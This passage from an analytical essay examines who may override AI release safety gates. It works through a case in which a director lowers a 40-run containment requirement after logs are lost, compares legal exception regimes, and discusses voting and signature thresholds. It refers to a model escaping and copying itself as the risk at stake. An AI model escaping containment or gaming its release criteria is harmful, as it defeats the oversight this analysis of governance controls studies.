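The verdict *v* = *f*(*E*) also depends on the criterion used in *f*, so changing the criterion can change the verdict. With the criterion written as *c*, the full formula is *v* = *f*(*E*, *c*). When *c* requires 40 logged runs, the verdict is unresolved. If the director lowers the requirement to 37, the same evidence yields a pass, and nobody has to falsify anything. Anyone who can edit the criteria after seeing the results can therefore override the gate without the record showing it as an override.

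Koch freezes the criteria before the final checks begin. People may propose changes for the next cycle, but they cannot weaken the criteria for the current one. Sun and colleagues go further by having their system write the acceptance criteria without access to the agent's work or the agent's account of it, so the agent cannot narrow its own goal.

A determined director might get around the freeze by cancelling the current cycle and opening a new one with a requirement of 37, or by leaving the criterion unchanged and declaring it irrelevant. Zabolotnii's contract allows a gate to be excluded as "non-applicable" if the policy records its scope and the reason. That is sensible for gates that really do not apply, but it gives considerable power to whoever decides whether a gate applies.

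An organisation can make such changes visible by keeping every version of the criteria, with the date and author of each change. A reader could then see that the requirement fell from 40 to 37 the day after the developer lost three logs. The record would show that the developer chose the new number after it knew the results, though it would not prove bad faith, since 37 runs might have been a reasonable requirement from the beginning. Reviewers could still treat the release as an exception, but they would have to be independent of the director. Koch says the Assurance Spine cannot prevent incorrect requirements or fraud by authorised people, and no record format can prevent them by itself.

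### Honest records and reckless permissions

An honest record may also make it easier to take a bad risk. Many directors who would refuse to falsify a finding, or fear being caught doing so, would sign an official exception, perhaps feeling that disclosure has dealt with the problem.

How much this matters depends on how many more releases go ahead and how much harm the honest record helps people prevent. Suppose *m* unsafe releases would happen through false passes and *n* through open exceptions. Let *r* be the share of the harm from open exceptions that people prevent because they know about the missing evidence, for example by limiting access or watching for an escape. If we ignore the benefits of release, open exceptions cause less harm only if *n*(1 − *r*) < *m*. If they raise the number of unsafe releases from 10 to 30, people have to prevent more than two-thirds of the harm from each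 release.

That might be realistic for a model that gives wrong answers, because the hospitals could check its work. It is much less realistic for a model that escapes and copies itself, because a warning in the file does little after the escape. No one has tested how people behave under these designs when they can proceed honestly, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The rule against promotion should therefore not count as a reason to grant an exception. It makes a permission easier to examine later. Limits on who may give permission, for how long and at what risk have to come from elsewhere. When the possible harm is large and irreversible, a developer can record the verdict accurately and still refuse the release.

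## What existing law lets an authority override

No statute in Europe or the United States requires 40 clean containment runs before an AI model's release. The developer in the example made that rule itself, so the director would not normally break the law just by waiving it. But legislatures and regulators have set safety gates for drugs, reactors, weapons and some AI systems, and have had to decide who may override them. Most chose some form of accountable exception, but they were much less consistent about what happens to the safety finding after an override.

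### Permission while a check is unfinished

The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

Article 46 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, lets a national market surveillance authority authorise a specific system before its assessment is finished. This authority, which polices products on sale, may do so only for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission covers one country and lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues. The provider must still finish the assessment without undue delay.

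This resembles the dispensation that suited the hospital case, because the obligation remains and only its date changes. But under the article's third paragraph, the authority may grant the permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. It can honestly conclude this when the evidence is complete and the formal procedure is late. If evidence were missing, as with the three lost logs, it could not, and an official who wanted the system in use would be tempted to upgrade the safety finding. Read literally, Article 46 lets an authority skip a procedure but does not let it release a system whose safety is unresolved.

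Other member states and the European Commission then have 15 days to object, and the authority must withdraw a permission that the Commission finds unjustified. In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without authorisation and request it during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard everything it produced.

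Article 46 would not help the director with a general-purpose model. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce their risks, but the models do not have to pass a conformity assessment before release.

American drug law deals with missing evidence more openly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise the emergency use of an unapproved drug or vaccine after the health secretary declares that circumstances justify it. It must be reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative available. Ordinary approval requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which normally means well-controlled clinical trials.

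When the FDA authorises a product for emergency use, it claims less than it would by approving the product, and it leaves the question of approval open. People who receive the product must have a chance to learn that the FDA has authorised it only for emergency use, what nobody yet knows about its risks, and that they may refuse it. The president can suspend this option for members of the armed forces.

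The FDA authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020 and approved it in August 2021, after reviewing longer follow-up of trial participants. It authorised hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with Covid-19 on 28 March 2020, then revoked the authorisation 79 days later because newer evidence suggested that the drug was unlikely to work. The FDA had never approved the drug for Covid-19, so it had no approval to retract.

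The weakness of an emergency use authorisation is that it has no fixed end date. It lasts until the FDA revokes it or the health secretary ends the declaration that allowed it. Some of the Covid-19 authorisations remained in force after the public health emergency ended in May 2023.

A rule for newer American reactors, published in the eCFR (the federal government's online text of its regulations), applies when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) finds deficiencies in the emergency plans for the area around a new plant. The operator may then run the reactor at no more than 5 per cent of full power, and only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds the plans for the site itself adequate. The limit normally ends 30 days after FEMA reports that the deficiencies are gone. Until then, the operator can run the reactor while the finding stands. This makes sense for a reactor because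 it can do less harm at 5 per cent power, but a model that can copy itself may have no equivalent of low power.

### Acting first and reporting afterwards

Some emergencies leave no time for an application. Section 50.54(x) of the federal rules on reactors lets an operator depart from a condition of the plant's licence in an emergency if the action is immediately necessary to protect public health and safety and no equally protective action within the licence is immediately apparent. For example, an operator might have to keep a pump running past its permitted limit to cool the reactor.

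Paragraph (y) requires at least a licensed senior operator at a working reactor to approve the departure before anyone acts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that this is the minimum rank, and that someone with more authority could also decide. The rule therefore does not guarantee that the person who knows the reactor best makes the final decision. A plant manager could overrule a reluctant operator, as Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

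A plant that departs from its technical specifications in an emergency must tell the NRC within an hour and send a written report later. The departure does not change the licence or show that the plant complied with it. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* gives the same emergency power to reactors licensed under a newer set of rules, so the regulators evidently still consider it useful. A related eCFR rule separates permission to restart from the emergency response. When a fuel reprocessing plant exceeds a safety limit and shuts down, the licensee must record the cause and may not restart until the NRC agrees.

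The director would probably fail the reactor test. The attacks on the hospitals are urgent, but the director has days to ask an outsider, and the hospitals may be able to disconnect the affected machines or repair them another way. The rule also allows the operator to accept one danger to avoid a more immediate one, so it would not cover a release meant mainly to meet a sales target.

A separate paragraph permits departures from the licence in a national security emergency established by Congress or the president. The action must be immediately necessary for an objective designated by the national command authority through the NRC. There must also be no immediately apparent alternative within the licence, so the licensee must still look for a safer option.

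Article 5 of the AI Act similarly bans police from using live facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing an imminent attack. The exceptions apply only in countries whose own law permits these uses. A judge or an independent administrative authority must normally authorise each use in advance, after concluding from objective evidence or clear indications that it is necessary and proportionate.

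In an urgent case the police may begin without this authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. They must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use. In an urgent case they may also postpone registering the system in an EU database, but they must still assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it.

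If authorisation is later refused, the police must delete what they gained from the unauthorised use, so the refusal has some effect. But deletion cannot undo what officers have already done. They may, for example, have stopped the wrong person.

### Human oversight and the 2026 amendments

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stop a system, decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversing an output can also let an action go ahead, as when an official reverses an AI system's rejection of a welfare application and allows the payment.

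Article 14 could create a difficulty for hard invariants. If a developer's release gate were itself a high-risk AI system, the article might require that a person be able to reverse its "fail" result. The developer can avoid this by counting the logs with an ordinary program, because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people.

Article 14 also contains a two-person rule for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so signing off without examining the match is not enough. EU or national lawmakers may waive this requirement in advance for policing, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate, but a match used under the waiver remains unconfirmed.

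Vietnam's AI law protects the power to intervene more directly. According to the World Economic Forum, it bans anyone from obstructing or disabling the mechanisms people use to oversee and control AI.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 14, Article 46 or the urgent-use rule in Article 5. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It did not postpone Article 46, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Authorities still have little use for the Article 46 exception because most of the requirements it relaxes are not yet in effect.

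The amendments also instruct the Commission to specify when Articles 9 to 15 may apply in a more limited form to AI in certain regulated products. This is possible only where other EU law gives equivalent protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. A provider could then lawfully skip a requirement in Article 14 without an emergency exception, because another law would already cover the risk.

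### An exemption despite an adverse finding

The Endangered Species Act forbids US federal agencies to carry out or permit actions that are likely to jeopardise a protected species. A wildlife agency assesses the proposed action in a biological opinion. If the opinion finds that the action is likely to jeopardise a species, a committee of senior officials can still exempt it. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*, quotes Pat Parenteau, a law professor who helped write the exemption provision, as saying that an exemption could result in a species' extinction.

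The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) describes the ordinary test for an exemption. The committee must find that the action has no reasonable and prudent alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, and that it has regional or national significance. The applicant must also have followed the rules in good faith. The committee takes the danger to the species as given and decides whether the action is worth it, which keeps the safety verdict separate from the permission, as proposed in the third position. The committee granted exemptions on this basis only in 1979 and 1992.

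In 2026 it used a different power. In a May 2025 opinion, the National Marine Fisheries Service had found that oil and gas work in the Gulf of Mexico could jeopardise the survival of Rice's whale unless the industry took precautions. A 2022 assessment had put the population at 51. The finding did not halt drilling, because the opinion also set out measures under which work could continue. Two industry associations welcomed the opinion, one of them because it feared that a gap between opinions would hold up permits, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *New NMFS opinion on oil, gas operations includes jeopardy finding*.

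On 13 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the committee that national security required an exemption. The Act says that the committee "shall grant" one if the defence secretary makes this finding. The committee unanimously approved the exemption on 31 March in a 15-minute meeting, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *An Endangered Species Act exemption reveals distrust of process Congress and courts* (2026).

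The committee's order, published in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), concludes that the usual application rules and standards do not apply once the defence secretary has made such a finding. On this reading, the defence secretary alone made the decision, even though six officials voted, because the committee had no power to refuse. The Congressional Research Service considers the statute unclear on whether the full process is still required.

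Hegseth argued that lawsuits over endangered species could halt production in the Gulf, which would disrupt military operations and benefit countries such as Iran and Russia. A real loss of fuel during a war could be a serious reason for an exception. But the threat he described came largely from people enforcing the Act in court, and an official could say the same about almost any safety law that slows an important industry.

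The order did not declare the whales safe, so the finding stayed in the record, but it soon lost most of its effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After ‘God Squad’ Action* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Louisiana, who had ordered the fisheries service to redo the opinion, withdrew that order in April because of the exemption. The government also asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over the opinion, arguing that the opinion no longer had legal force. The court dismissed the case as moot on 25 June (Holland & Knight, 2026), and with the judge's order also withdrawn, nobody has to establish whether the finding was right.

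An exemption can leave a finding unchanged and still remove anyone's reason to check it, update it or act on it. This is a more serious problem for the third position than the sceptic's worry about labels that nobody reads. To prevent it, a rule would have to preserve the duty to finish the investigation as well as the recorded finding.

The exemption also lasts much longer than most emergencies. It covers existing leases and those issued until about 2029, for as long as the work continues. The opinion assumed that a lease could run for 40 years, so the exemption could still apply in the late 2060s. The agencies must keep the protective measures already in their programme.

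Courts have not yet decided whether the exemption was lawful. Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) reports that a district court dismissed three challenges by environmental groups because only the appeals courts could hear them. The groups had also filed petitions there but later withdrew them. In the remaining case, oil and gas interests dispute whether the committee may attach protective measures to an exemption. Argument is due on 6 January 2027.

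### Waivers inside the government

The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before formal development and again before they are fielded. They check, among other things, whether commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The deputy secretary of defense may waive this senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

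The waiver lets the department proceed without the senior officials' conclusion, but it does not record that the weapon passed. The directive sets no general time limit on the waiver. The department wrote the directive and can rewrite it, although Congress requires notice of any change within 30 days.

Federal rules on AI in civilian agencies allow waivers too. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. These practices include testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight.

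A federal agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more requirements for a particular AI system. The officer must first explain in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, why compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must track its waivers, report them to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary.

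A waiver granted because compliance would increase risk resembles the reactor rule, since it lets an official break a safety rule for the sake of safety. A waiver granted because compliance would impede operations is much easier to apply too broadly. The chief AI officer works for the agency whose operations are at stake, and nobody outside the agency has to approve the waiver beforehand. The officer can waive the test itself, in which case the agency uses a system whose safety verdict is unresolved. The memorandum does not apply to private developers.

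### Rules without exceptions

The clearest legal limits that no authority may override are in human rights treaties. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend some rights during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The state must tell the other parties which rights it has suspended and why, and tell them when the suspension ends. It may never suspend others, including the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

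Under Article 2(2) of the Convention against Torture, "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" may justify torture. Article 2(3) rules out orders from a superior as a justification, so an interrogator cannot use a superior's written approval as a defence.

A state can always obey rules like the ban on torture by not doing what they prohibit. The 40-run rule requires a developer to have evidence, and a broken disk can leave the developer without it through nobody's fault. This difference helps explain why lawmakers attach exceptions to so many testing requirements but refuse them for torture. A testing requirement could still be absolute, because the developer can ordinarily comply just as easily by not releasing the model.

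Governments can still dispute what an absolute rule forbids. The covenant prohibits taking life "arbitrarily", so a government that cannot suspend the rule may claim that a killing was not arbitrary. In August 2002 the US Justice Department advised that physical pain amounted to torture under the American statute only if it matched the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. The department withdrew the advice in 2004. The ban stayed in place throughout, but government lawyers had redefined what counted as a violation, much as the director might lower the requirement from 40 runs to 37.

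The AI Act's prohibitions, such as its ban on social scoring, have no emergency path either, and Article 46 does not apply to them. From 2 December 2026, the 2026 amendments also ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban on abuse material includes an exception for cases that national law treats as legitimate, such as police investigations, but no official can grant further exceptions later.

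### When the authority also makes the finding

In most of these regimes, a lawful permission leaves the original finding unchanged. But the law can also let a senior official replace the finding, as the 2016 approval of eteplirsen shows. Sarepta Therapeutics developed the drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. The drug's main study had 12 patients.

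The company sought accelerated approval, which requires an effect on a measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company used dystrophin, a protein these patients lack. In a later group of patients, the average dystrophin level rose from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of normal after 48 weeks. In April 2016 the FDA's outside advisers voted seven to six that the evidence did not meet the standard for accelerated approval. The agency's reviewers also opposed approval.

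Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, concluded that the increase was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Ellis Unger, a senior official on the review, formally disputed her decision. He wrote in his appeal that she had also said the company "needed to be capitalized", meaning it needed money to continue its research. The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock, and the agency approved the drug in September.

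The finding changed from "not shown" to "shown" although the evidence had not changed. This was lawful because the statute assigns the finding to the agency, and its reviewers only advise. Woodcock was like Austin's umpire, whose verdict has official effect because of his office. But her approval could not make the drug work, and according to the approved label, nobody had established a clinical benefit.

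It is harder to say whether this was promotion. If Woodcock judged the science differently from her staff, she was applying expertise to a vague standard, which a statute may reasonably require. The company's finances and the lack of other treatments could at most justify permitting the drug's use, since neither affects whether dystrophin levels predict clinical benefit. An auditor who removed every signature and worked out the verdict again would still have to decide what "reasonably likely" means, which was the point in dispute. The published memos at least show that the reviewers disagreed with her.

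The FDA took a different route when it approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease in June 2021. None of its 11 outside advisers had voted to accept the more favourable trial as primary evidence of effectiveness. The agency then granted accelerated approval based on the drug's effect on amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain. It had not asked the advisers to vote on that basis. The agency changed the criterion after seeing the results, which made the same evidence sufficient for approval. Biogen, the manufacturer, announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

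### Why a lawful override may still be negligent

A person who has the power to proceed can still be negligent in using it. In American negligence law, compliance with a statute or regulation usually counts as evidence of care, but a court can still find that a reasonable person would have taken more precautions. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the harm, *L* (*B* < *PL*).

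Suppose the director may lawfully release the model, but a monitored connection costing $50,000 would eliminate a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000, so skipping the connection would be negligent under Hand's formula. A court would also consider whether the loss was foreseeable, and the entry "three logs lost for an unknown reason" would help an injured person show that it was. This gives the developer a motive to change the finding to a "pass", but a false "pass" could expose it to a fraud claim, which would probably be worse than a negligence claim.

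Legislators can separately protect people who use an emergency power from such claims. The PREP Act of 2005 lets the health secretary shield manufacturers and others from most claims over emergency medical products, except in cases of wilful misconduct. The FDA's authorisation alone does not provide that protection.

A company's internal rule gives injured people less to rely on than a statute does. The board can usually amend the rule, and outsiders can rarely enforce it. In many American states, breaking a safety statute can itself establish carelessness, whereas breaking an internal rule is normally only evidence of it. Courts have good reason to treat the two differently, because companies would hesitate to adopt strict rules if each one automatically increased their liability.

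However, a statute can give a company's rule legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If such a framework included the 40-run rule without an exception, the director's release could break state law. The release would not break this part of the law if the framework allowed the director to make exceptions and the director followed its terms. The developer may change the framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

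The same Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, and a violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. A developer could therefore release a model under a valid exception and still break the law by falsely telling the public that the model had passed the containment test.

### How the rules compare

How closely these rules control an exception depends on more than urgency. Police searching for a kidnapped child must apply to a judge or independent authority within 24 hours, while the exemption for oil and gas work in the Gulf may last for decades. Controls can also remain in place after an appeal to national security, since a reactor operator must still consider alternatives within the licence. Controls are weakest where the official who declares the need also decides the outcome, as under the Endangered Species Act.

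None of the emergency powers and waivers requires an official to record missing evidence as a pass. Article 46 comes closest, because the authority must conclude that a system meets the requirements before the formal assessment is complete.

| Rule | Who decides | Condition | How long | Record | The safety finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 46 | National market surveillance authority | Exceptional public reasons, and a conclusion that the system meets the requirements | Limited period during the assessment | Notice to the Commission and member states | Formal assessment stays open; the authority adds its own conclusion |
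| AI Act, Article 5, urgent use | Police, then a judge or independent authority | Urgent need for a permitted purpose | 24 hours to request authorisation | Request and notices to two authorities | No change; deletion of data after a refusal |
| AI Act, Article 14, exception to two-person check | EU or national legislature | The check is disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum | As the law provides | The law itself | The match stays unconfirmed |
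| FDA emergency use | FDA, after the health secretary's declaration | Product may be effective, benefits outweigh risks, no adequate alternative | Until revocation or the end of the declaration | Public notice and fact sheets | Product stays unapproved |
| Reactor rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | At least a licensed senior operator | Immediate danger and no equivalent action within the licence | While the emergency need lasts | Notice within an hour, then a written report | Departure from the licence stays on record |
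| Endangered Species Act, national security | Defence secretary; the committee must agree | Exemption necessary for national security | Duration of the activities | Published order | Survives on paper but loses most of its legal effect |
| Directive 3000.09 | Deputy secretary of defense | Urgent military need | No general limit | Internal waiver | Senior review stays undone; legal review still applies |
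| Memorandum M-25-21 | Agency's chief AI officer | Compliance would raise overall risk or impede critical operations | Until the agency ends the waiver | Written reasons, report and public summary | The waived practice stays undone |
| Accelerated drug approval | FDA | Effect reasonably likely to predict a benefit | Until withdrawal | Approval, label and review memos | The agency's finding replaces the reviewers' |
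| Treaty bans on torture | Nobody | None | Never | None | No official can authorise the act |

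## Whether votes and signature thresholds add evidence

Some of these laws require more than one person to agree. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match, and six officials voted for the Gulf exemption, although they read the statute as requiring them to grant it. An AI developer might likewise require signatures from three of five senior staff instead of leaving the decision to the director. This signature threshold spreads the power to permit a release. The signatures may also seem to be evidence about the three lost runs, because several experienced people are unlikely to all be wrong.

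A signature by itself shows who agreed to what. If the signers use digital keys, a computer can confirm that a listed key signed this exact document and that nobody has altered it since. The wireless-control system in *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* ties each approval to one version of the network's settings and checks that this version is still current just before it acts. In 13 valid trials on an emulated radio network, the settings had changed since the approval, and the system refused to act every time. This check doesn't test whether the approved action is safe.

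A vote can add evidence when the voter has looked into the question. An engineer who examines the failed disk and finds that it broke at random has learned something new about the lost logs. In the earlier notation, that finding belongs in the evidence *E*, whether or not the engineer has any authority, while their signature on the release form belongs in *A*.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best argument for counting votes as evidence comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose five reviewers each have a 70 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a model is safe, and their errors are independent. A majority is right if at least three of them are:

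10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84.

The group is therefore right about 84 per cent of the time, and a group of 11 would be right about 92 per cent of the time. By Condorcet's theorem, the figure approaches certainty as the group grows, as long as every member is equally competent and more likely to be right than wrong. If each reviewer were right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five would be right about 32 per cent of the time, and adding reviewers would lower that figure further.

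When reviewers differ in ability, a majority vote can also be less accurate than the best reviewer alone. If one engineer is right 90 per cent of the time and two colleagues are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right only 79 per cent of the time.

Independence is harder to achieve than competence. If all five reviewers rely on the same incomplete report and are wrong together, they are right 70 per cent of the time, the same as one reviewer. A secret ballot does not solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that people who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, training or a noisy room.

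Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out how much shared evidence limits a group. In their model, the facts produce a body of evidence, and the jurors respond only to that evidence. Let *q* be the chance that the evidence points to the truth, and let *M* be the chance that a majority reads it as an ideal observer would. In the simplest version, the majority is right with probability

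*qM* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *M*).

The second term covers the case in which the evidence misleads but the majority misreads it and so reaches the right answer by luck. Adding jurors moves *M* towards 1, so the whole expression approaches *q* as its limit.

Suppose the containment report misleads its readers one time in five, so *q* = 0.8, and each reviewer reads it as an ideal observer would five times in six. Each reviewer is then right 70 per cent of the time, as before. A majority of five is right 78 per cent of the time, and adding reviewers cannot raise that above 80 per cent. Even when all five agree, they are right only 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 99 per cent for five independent reviewers who all agree and are each right 70 per cent of the time.

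The lost logs are a further problem because their absence supports neither "safe" nor "unsafe". An ideal reader of the 37 remaining logs would answer "unresolved", but a ballot with only "safe" and "unsafe" as options doesn't allow that answer. The votes would then mostly reflect how cautious the reviewers are.

The developer could come closer to Condorcet's conditions by asking each reviewer to carry out a new containment run instead of reading the old report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which several doctors each test the same patient for a virus. Something about the patient's body could still spoil every test, just as a fault in the developer's closed environment could spoil every run. If the runs went well, the developer could put their results in the record, and a vote would add no further evidence.

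### Agreeing on the release but not on the reason

A vote can also produce a decision that no shared reason supports. Suppose either of two reasons would justify the 14-day release. One is that the disk failed at random, so that the 37 remaining runs are nearly as good as 40. The other is that the hospitals' connection is so restricted that an escaped model could not spread. Three signers vote:

| Signer | The disk failed at random | The connection would contain an escape | Release |
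|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second | No | Yes | Yes |
| Third | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The release wins by two votes to one, although the signers reject each reason for it by two votes to one. Every signer has been consistent, but a reviewer who later asks why the group released the model will find that most members thought the disk might not have failed at random, and most thought the connection might not hold.

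Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986, using a court with three judges and a claim for breach of contract. One majority finds that there was a valid contract and another finds that the defendant broke it, but only one judge believes both, so the defendant wins. The problem is known as the doctrinal paradox, and *Paradoxes*, an introduction from the London School of Economics, credits it with starting the modern study of how groups combine judgments. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, in general, no voting rule can meet four conditions at once. It would have to accept any consistent set of opinions, treat all members equally, settle each claim in the same way from the votes on that claim alone, and always give a complete and consistent set of answers. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*,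 insists on separating the court's problem from List and Pettit's more general one, and traces the later theory to the general one.

A group can never contradict itself if it stops requiring an answer to every question and adopts only what all its members believe. The three signers here agree on nothing, so this rule leaves both reasons and the release itself unresolved, which describes their position fairly accurately.

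If the signers have to decide anyway, they can vote on the reasons and let the result determine the release. Suppose both reasons are false, and each signer has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly accepting each one. A vote on the release itself approves it about 30 per cent of the time. If a majority must accept the same reason, the figure falls to about 20 per cent. When exactly one reason is true and the signers judge each reason correctly 80 per cent of the time, voting on reasons lowers the approval rate only slightly, from 93 to 91 per cent. It also gives the developer a stated reason to write on the form, which an accountable exception needs.

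### How many approvals to require

Different thresholds make different mistakes more likely. Suppose five independent reviewers each have a 70 per cent chance of approving a safe release and a 30 per cent chance of approving an unsafe one.

| Approvals required | Unsafe release approved | Safe release blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 83.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 47.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 16.3% | 16.3% |
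| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 47.2% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 0.2% | 83.2% |

When an unsafe release would do far more harm than a delay, a developer should choose a rule near the bottom of the table and accept that it will block many safe releases. But if the reviewers all rely on the same report and make the same mistakes, both error rates are 30 per cent in every row, so raising the threshold from three signatures to five adds no protection.

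Letting any reviewer veto a release has the same effect as requiring unanimous approval if everyone votes, but the rules differ when someone is absent. If three of the five reviewers are on holiday, a rule that requires five approvals blocks the release. A rule that lets the release proceed unless somebody objects depends on the two remaining reviewers, who will both miss the danger 9 per cent of the time. Silence should therefore not count as approval at a safety gate.

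The choice also depends on whether the voters are answering the same question. Majority voting can cancel out errors when five people judge one fact. In the wireless-control design, each verifier checks a different condition. For example, one checks that each service keeps its guaranteed minimum network capacity, and another checks that capacity is divided fairly. Fair division cannot make up for a service falling below its minimum, so the design lets one veto reject the action and sends other split votes to a person.

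This caution reduces the number of actions approved. In the simulations, each verifier vetoed with a probability of 0.05 + 0.3*r* + 0.2*λ*, where *r* is the action's risk score and *λ* is the load on the network. A verifier that did not veto referred the action to a person 5 per cent of the time and otherwise approved it. With *r* and *λ* both at 0.5, each verifier approves with a probability of about 0.67. If the votes are independent, two verifiers both approve about 44 per cent of actions, and four all approve about 20 per cent. The votes were randomly generated, so the simulations test how the rule behaves but not how accurately real verifiers would judge.

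Approval by every verifier is also not sufficient in this design, because the system still rejects an action if its estimated risk is too high or a required step is unfinished. When a service condition is unknown, the system must fetch more evidence, which the verifiers are meant to use to calculate how far the action would stay within each limit. A vote based on such a calculation adds evidence because the verifier has measured something. If the system cannot get the evidence, it rejects the action without a vote.

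A threshold of *k* signatures also means little unless the reader knows how many people could have signed. In the example above, requiring three approvals from a panel of five lets an unsafe release through about 16 per cent of the time. If the director may collect the three signatures from a list of 20 people, that rises to about 96 per cent. The record should therefore list everyone the director asked, including those who refused.

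Signature thresholds are better at stopping one thief or one rogue employee from acting alone. If each of five keys has an independent 1 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets three of them is about 1 in 100,000. This protection, too, depends on the keys being compromised independently. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes an October 2024 attack on the lending service Radiant Capital, in which thieves took about $50 million using compromised hardware wallets, the devices that hold signing keys. A valid signature therefore does not prove even that the key's owner agreed.

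### Emergency powers in blockchain systems

Radiant Capital runs on blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers that many computers maintain under the same rules. Many blockchain systems let someone freeze funds or stop the software after a theft, although supporters often present the rules as unchangeable. These systems are a rare source of data on how groups of different sizes use emergency powers.

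Elem and Talmon classify the powers by scope and authority. The scope, from broadest to narrowest, can be the whole network, one asset, one application, one feature of an application, or individual accounts. The authority can be a signer set (a fixed list of people who hold keys), a delegated body such as an emergency council, or a governance process in which a whole community votes.

They collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. In 601 of these, an emergency power could in principle have helped, and in 130 somebody used one. They verified the details of 52 interventions:

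| Authority | Verified cases | Typical time to contain the incident | Average containment success | Value protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signer set | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| Delegated body | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
| Governance process | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

The cases in the table are too different to show that larger groups decide better. The 87.8 per cent is an average of only five scores, and several of the votes behind them dealt with recovering money after others had already contained the theft. In May 2025, for example, thieves took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network. The operators of the network's computers first froze $162 million of it by refusing to process transactions from two addresses. A vote then authorised the recovery of the frozen money, with 90.9 per cent of the voting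 stake in favour, but it did not establish who owned the two addresses.

The difference in speed is more believable, since a few people with keys can act sooner than a community can hold a vote. Speed matters because losses mount while an attack continues. Elem and Talmon write the expected cost of an arrangement *m* as

*C*(*m*) + Σ Pr(*h*) · [*T*(*m*) · *D*(*h*) + *B*(*m*)],

where the sum covers the possible kinds of attack *h*. *T* is the time to contain the attack, *D* is the damage per unit of time, and *B* is the disruption that the intervention causes to everyone else. *C* is the standing cost of concentrated power, which users bear even if nobody ever uses the power, because its holders could abuse it or lose their keys.

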